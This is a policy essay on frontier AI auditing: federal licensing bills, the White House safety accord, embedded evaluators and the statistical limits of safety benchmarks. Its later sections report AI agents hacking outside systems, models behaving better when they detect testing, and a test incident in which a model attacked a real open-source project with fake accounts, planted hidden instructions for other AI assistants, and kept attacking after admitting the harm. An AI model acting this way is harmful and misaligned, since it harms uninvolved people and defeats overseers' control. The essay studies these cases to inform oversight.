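Many of the contributors have a professional interest in this proposal, including Ball and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the testing company UL Solutions. The paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their interest is a reason for caution about the preference for private auditors over public ones, but it matters less for the assurance levels, which would apply equally well to government testers. The levels also show that under any bill, the public would at first get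 AAL-2 at best, whoever did the auditing.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

The first federal bill to license IVOs grew out of a much broader draft. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the draft would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

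Obernolte and Trahan introduced the June draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, seven weeks later, on 23 July. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override fewer state laws than the draft, and its sponsors tightened some definitions. The draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the July bill, training a large enough model is sufficient. The sponsors also required developers to report any incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

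Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, criticised the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser later called FRONTIER the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its auditing provisions.

### Which developers need an IVO

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

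| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance with it every year |
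| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain an IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The annual audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The IVO has to judge whether the framework is good enough, but only the richest developers need one.

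Under the revenue test, a company could spend $20 billion developing a powerful model, keep it for its own researchers, and earn almost nothing. It would stay in the lowest tier, where no audit is compulsory. Spending would be a better test than revenue, because the most worrying model may well be one that nobody outside the company has used.

### How an IVO gets its licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant must submit a plan covering its tests, staff, any subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date. It must also explain how it will get a developer to correct problems. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

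The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan, or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the bill's safety standard, unless it can show that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

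The threat of a lawsuit is much weaker. FRONTIER would make an IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe if it held a licence when it assessed the model, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. SB 813 would have protected developers instead. Few firms might want the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity also covers an IVO that was careless.

No developer would need an IVO under the July bill unless the Under Secretary licensed one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due at the end of June. If the Under Secretary then took three months to issue the licence, developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire an IVO.

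### What the IVO inspects and reports

The developer chooses a licensed IVO and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer can impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO must report any serious limit on its access. These access rights are closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. The assessment also covers the developer's internal use of its models.

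The IVO has to decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves weapons, serious crimes by the model or loss of control.

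This standard leaves much to judgement. Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $40 billion, and an IVO estimates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which IVO is right. The standard also permits more risk from a more useful model, even if the developer could cheaply make it safer.

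An IVO must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has a week after that to say whether the plan is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If, between reports, the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days.

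### The 72-hour referral and the emergency order

If an IVO determines that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches this conclusion, so an IVO could spend three weeks debating an ambiguous result without missing the deadline. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

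The Secretary may then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. Normally the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can apply for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the application. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. A developer that disobeys faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who disobey wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

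A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force while the case proceeds. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. A Secretary could therefore keep a developer that competes with the president's friends off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

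The July bill does limit political control in another way, by making these orders the *only* means the federal government, including the president, has to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the White House could not have used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 on that ground, as it might have wished to in June, though it could have given a different reason.

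### The revised bill and the states

Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and the most important change concerns state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It still contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

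Leaving room for the states matters because state laws are ahead of federal law, even if they have focused more on disclosure than on audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. An IVO would also assess the quality of those frameworks.

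A new California bill would go beyond disclosure and place independent safety auditors inside frontier AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER would have barred the state from adopting such a requirement.

### When the audited company pays

An IVO that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. The July FRONTIER bill does not specify who pays the IVO, but it has the developer "retain" one, which normally means paying it. For the annual compliance audit, the bill explicitly allows the developer to pay the auditor but forbids making the fee depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. Credit-rating agencies faced the same temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid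 them to rate the banks' own products.

Supporters reply that an IVO has more to lose by being lenient, because a harsh report may drive away one client, but without a licence it would lose them all. This deterrent is weaker for a firm with few clients. Suppose an IVO has ten equally valuable clients and is sure to lose one if it writes a harsh report. Leniency saves a tenth of its income, so it pays only if the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. With two clients, leniency saves half its income, so it pays whenever that chance is below 50%. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so most IVOs would have very few clients.

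The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which also keep auditors honest, but it shows why the government has to supervise them well. The July bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and a different IVO could carry it out. Frequent checks would make leniency riskier. Congress's own auditors would also report every year on the IVO market and any threats to its independence.

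Brundage and colleagues go further and propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund and the government could assign each of them an IVO. That would remove most of the conflict of interest and still leave the testing to private experts. But it would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark relied on to keep tests quick and cheap, and IVOs would compete for the government's approval instead.

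### Releasing a model without an outside decision

A more basic weakness of the July FRONTIER bill is that it never requires anyone outside the company to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. The developer must publish its own risk assessment by the time of release, but it does not need the IVO's agreement. If the IVO reported in January and the developer released a new model in February, the next regular report might not arrive until July. The Secretary could stop the model in the meantime only after finding that the danger was imminent, so a model with mediocre safeguards could go on sale if there was no obvious emergency.

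Supporters can answer that the IVO assesses the developer continuously, not only when a report is due. This includes the developer's internal use of models, so the IVO should know about the February model before customers do. If the model invalidates the IVO's earlier findings, the IVO has to report this within seven days. The emergency powers also cover development and internal use, so the Secretary doesn't have to wait for a launch.

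This is a good argument for continuous auditing, but someone still has to decide whether a model can be released. Otherwise, an IVO could report serious weaknesses, and the developer could promise to fix them but legally release the model while the two were still discussing the fixes.

A bill from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would close this gap. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, endorsed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Like FRONTIER, it includes a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. However, Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs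 would do the testing, so the official deciding on approval would rely mainly on their evidence.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer can launch a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the developer must wait for the regulator's approval. If the evidence is unclear, a developer could therefore launch under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

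If release required approval, a developer with a product worth billions waiting would also press its IVO for a quick and favourable report, so it would matter even more who chose and paid the IVO. MONITOR would lose some of the political independence that makes private auditing attractive, because the executive branch would have to approve every launch. Unless the law set a deadline and let the developer appeal, a hostile administration could block a release by leaving the application unanswered, without having to justify an emergency order.

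## The case for verification arranged by developers

Some people want each developer to test its own systems, choose the outsiders who check the results, and decide when to release, with no official able to delay a model. Most testing of frontier models already works roughly this way. The Trump administration prefers this approach to a new law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company brings in an outside auditor. Supporters of this approach therefore disagree with supporters of government testing or licensed auditors mostly about who controls the outsider.

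### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

A developer's staff follow a model through months of training and know what data went into it, which early versions misbehaved and which safeguards are new. An outside tester has to work much of this out from documents and the finished model, often in a few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, cites this knowledge as a reason outside assessment should complement internal safety work rather than replace it. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that companies worried about their models are free to throttle them.

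Developers can also act quickly. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping a model, while a developer can stop one because an engineer is worried by the test results. A developer can also adopt a better test as soon as one is available, but an agency may have to consult the public before it changes a binding standard.

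Verification arranged by the developer also exposes its secrets to fewer people. The developer's staff already know them, whereas testing in a government laboratory, even a well-guarded one, would share them with others. An evaluator who works at the developer's offices, on its machines, does not need to take any confidential material away.

Supporters add that developers have good reasons to be careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said of the signatories (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit because its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. This incentive works well for harms that a company could pay for. But a company can't lose more than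 it has, so a disaster that causes damage worth ten times its total value costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it.

The argument from knowledge also assumes that managers listen to the employees who have that knowledge. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Managers might have found an outside verifier harder to ignore, even though it would have known less than those employees.

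### The fear of an unwritten licence

Free-market critics worry that even a voluntary government test could turn into a licence that no legislature approved. Suppose CAISI usually tests models for two weeks before release, and one developer launches without waiting. It has broken no law, but customers will ask what it was hiding, and if the model does harm, a court may treat the missing test as evidence of carelessness. Most developers would therefore wait. An official could then delay a model by testing it slowly, without giving a reason or facing an appeal.

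Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", in which companies may launch new products by default and officials deal with problems as they appear. He has criticised proposals to license AI developers, partly because large companies can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than new competitors can. This objection is weaker against laws that apply only to developers spending billions, and dealing with problems as they appear is a poor way to handle harms such as an epidemic.

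Civil libertarians have a related objection, that requiring government approval for AI models could restrict speech. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. It is unsettled whether courts would treat an AI model the same way, but a government that approves models before release could also favour those whose political answers it likes. Tests confined to weapons and hacking would carry less of this risk, and Britain's institute has already dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work.

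A law with deadlines, published standards and a right of appeal would remove much of the uncertainty that makes an unwritten licence objectionable, but it would not satisfy people who object to any licence. Private evaluators appeal to them because a developer who thinks one evaluator is slow or unfair can hire another, although a developer who merely dislikes the findings can do the same.

### The White House accord

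The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

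Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company agreed to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking other systems
- empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
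- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from these teams and auditors and oversee the response

Some of the companies were already doing some of this. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text acknowledges that the commitments could become law.

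Trump also said he was considering a board of ten people to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By December, the administration had an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

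| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

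A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check against, which is a little odd. The companies have also said only that they will "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and so would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out. But the gap is real, and two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

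The phrase "operating as intended" leaves an even bigger gap, because the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer sets up a filter to catch 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and an auditor confirms that it does. The control passes, though 40% of those requests still get through. The annual audit in the July FRONTIER bill has the same weakness, but under that bill the largest developers would also need an IVO.

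The December dates cover hiring the auditor but not finishing the audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met its commitment, even if the auditor does not report until 2028. The report goes to the committee of the company's board. The four commitments do not require the company to give a copy to the government, customers or the public.

A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and expects the companies to police each other. They have a reason to point out a rival's failure, but each would probably hesitate if it had missed a deadline itself. They would also struggle to spot most of their rivals' failures if the reports stayed inside the companies.

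A similar pledge followed in Europe on 9 November, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the pledge includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

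### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

Drawing on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum identifies three purposes for the work outside assessors do for developers: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor might rerun a test, especially if the result was surprising or fell just short of a danger threshold. Rerunning a test sometimes reveals scoring errors or shows that a small change in wording alters the answer. The assessor might also ask whether the test, such as a quiz on pathogens, measures the right thing. In a holistic review, the assessor checks the whole argument, from the test results to the claim that the model is safe, for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

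When the purpose of an outside assessment is robustness, assessors choose their own methods. They may attack the safeguards as a criminal would, and so find dangers that the developer's tests were not designed to detect. When the purpose is supplementation, the outsider joins the developer's own assessment, as a virologist might at a company that has none, which is useful but does not give the public a second opinion.

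The pilots that OpenAI announced on 16 November include all three kinds of work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will work with the company as "embedded assessors". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is mainly doing confirmation. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's work is closer to robustness, because METR will run its own searches and experiments to find misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

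Apollo Research is doing some of both. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mostly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which would make it supplementation.

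OpenAI presents these pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But as the parties describe them, none of the pilots tests whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons, though the accord names both. A company can apparently satisfy the accord's call for an outside assessor without having an outsider examine some of the risks that worry governments most.

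### How an internal auditor would report to the board

The accord's internal team and board committee resemble an arrangement that banks and listed companies have used for decades. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they check cannot easily suppress their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at an AI developer.

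A Chief Audit Executive would identify the company's most serious risks and propose an audit plan for the coming months. Once the board approved the plan, the auditors would examine the controls it listed and report back. They could work at three levels. For the claim that a model does not help novices build chemical weapons, they would check at the model level whether the company's tests reflect how the model behaves. At the system level, they would check whether monitoring catches people who try to misuse the model, and at the governance level, whether an executive could release the model over the safety team's objections.

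Findings about governance last longer and cost less than findings about models, which go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that outside auditors now examine governance at frontier developers, so internal auditors could fill that gap. They could also give staff another route to the board when executives ignore their warnings.

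The company could hire its own Chief Audit Executive and bring in outside specialists, showing them only the secrets they needed for their part of the work. This would limit leaks, although a fully external team might be more independent. An internal auditor is only as independent as the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so directors who sided with an auditor against him could lose their seats.

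### How METR and others get money and access

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It relies on donations, although developers have given it free use of their models. Apollo Research is a for-profit company and has investors instead. Neither has a legal right to examine a model, so each has to negotiate access with developers.

Evaluators have mainly their reputation to offer. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains more from a respected evaluator than from an unknown one, and the evaluator can refuse to lend its name to work it considers too limited. In its OpenAI pilot, METR obtained versions of the model from different stages of training, records of what the model did, and reports from the systems that monitor it. METR can set its own priorities within the limits it agreed with OpenAI on the training run and access.

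Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

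The evaluators' personal connections are also in dispute. METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort and has long been interested in risks from AI.

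METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to testing frontier models. Both points are fair, but an honest investigator can still find it awkward to criticise a spouse's colleagues or a former employer. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer also still needs its permission to test its models, and could lose that access after a harsh report.

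Bringing in people from outside AI safety could widen the pool. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and the AICPA, an accountants' professional body, now offers a joint service that combines its usual examination of a company's security controls with tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai argues that audits need both accountants, who know how to examine controls, and technical evaluators, who know how models behave. Recruiting more widely would make the field less dependent on a few friends and former colleagues, but it would not quickly produce more people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities.

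### When the developer sets the terms

Developers can also promise more access than they later give. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The November pilots are much more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit credible evaluators.

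Supporters would say that restricted access in November is better than full access under a law that Congress may never pass. The pilots let evaluators look at training and internal use, which a test just before public release can miss. Government testing in the United States and Britain also depends on developers' consent for now, so it does not yet guarantee access either. But the pilots are short, and OpenAI does not have to renew them. A company that expects a bad result can let an agreement lapse, or steer the next one towards a subject on which it expects to do better.

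Control over publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. Computer security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But publishing the finding that a company skipped a test gives attackers little help, and delaying it mainly protects the company.

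OpenAI has taken a similar approach to accidents. In September, after identifying six new incidents involving its models, it proposed a voluntary system for reporting such incidents publicly, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety group SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill. The companies that most need to report may not do so, and a developer that reports honestly could look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't.

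## What benchmark tests can show about a safety claim

Government testers, licensed auditors and evaluators chosen by a developer would all run largely the same tests. If those tests cannot show whether a safety claim is true, changing who runs them will not help much. The choice between public and private auditors therefore depends partly on how much anyone can learn by giving a model tasks and scoring the results.

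Most safety claims are about what a model can't or won't do, and a passing result supports such a claim only if the test would have detected a failure.

### Why a model can look safer than it is

A test may not reveal everything a model can do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they attacked outsiders unrelated to the task. One of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs. It tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, and the researchers think longer tests might have produced a higher figure.

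Opus 4.8 and two other models also tended to give practical reasons for not completing an attack, such as being unable to open an email account. A model that stops for practical reasons may look restrained in a test but attack more often when the target is easier.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. If the benchmark measures dangerous knowledge, a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The effect is the opposite on a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests may still help with others.

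A benchmark saturates when most models get nearly everything right. The best model got only about 67% of the DualChem chemistry questions right, so that test can still be used to compare models. If next year's models all scored 98%, the test could not show which knew the most, or whether any could guide a novice through the practical work. The auditor would need a harder test or an uplift trial with real people.

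Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Testers may miss this because a good result gives them no obvious reason to doubt it.

### Secret questions and joint tests

The simplest protection against leaks is to keep the questions secret, as Scale AI did with DualChem. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using unpublished test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A public body is a sensible choice to hold this data because it has no model of its own to train and can test every developer's model on the same questions.

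If the model runs on the developer's computers, NIST has to send its test questions to those computers. NIST would then need the developer either to promise not to keep the questions or to provide a copy of the model that NIST can run itself. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a badly worded question or a wrong answer key. Fresh questions don't fix weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

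Government institutes have also tried testing models together. Their network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

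The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led another, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Safeguards that worked in one language were sometimes weaker in another, so an auditor who tests only in English has little basis for a claim about users who write in Kiswahili. Automated graders and human reviewers also sometimes disagreed.

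A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The main purpose of these exercises is to improve testing methods, so the results are not a joint judgment of any model's safety.

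The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, in July 2026. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Automated grading lets a small team run thousands of trials in the same way, but a grader that misses a certain kind of failure will probably miss it in every trial.

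### What a thousand clean trials prove

Suppose an auditor asks a model for help with a chemical weapon 1,000 times and it refuses every time. The auditor still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, because a rare failure might not have shown up.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5%, which gives a *p* of about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a result with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

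An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower that bound to one in a million at 95% confidence, the auditor would need about three million trials with no failures.

Some serious failures are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If each incident corresponds to one transcript, the rate is about one in 47,000. At that rate, an auditor who ran 1,000 trials would have about a 98% chance of finding no such incident.

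The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. In the UK AISI challenges, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1%. But the researchers used 100 scenarios and ran each one three times. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

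Real use further weakens the test's bound on the failure rate, because users' questions are not a random sample of the auditor's. A criminal will look for wording that the auditor never tried, and can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 500 attempts would give about a 78% chance of at least one success. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader misses half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of 0.6% rather than 0.3%. The bound applies only to the version the auditor tested.

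### How a UK AISI test reached a real software project

In July 2026, a test of hacking skill led a model to attack real people. UK AISI was using two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into to find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August. To bring out the models' full ability, UK AISI gave them internet access, which a human attacker would have, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

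Almost all of the trouble came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, Deutscher (2026) explains that the model first tried and failed to break into the network by permitted means. It then found that one of the servers sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It planned to put malicious code in a real GitHub project and wait for the server to download it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software that the target uses.

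Mythos 5 submitted the code under a fake identity. When the project's maintainer objected, it rewrote the code and used another fake account to argue for it. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer never accepted the code, and Mythos 5 was still arguing for it when it used up its computing allowance.

UK AISI noticed the problem on 28 July because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Its staff stopped every run within an hour. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs and found no resulting harm. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

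Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so UK AISI wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

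After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they acknowledged it would do harm. For three of them, the mismatch largely disappeared when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, a benchmark of questions about right and wrong would have been a poor guide to what these models did, because they gave reassuring answers and then attacked.

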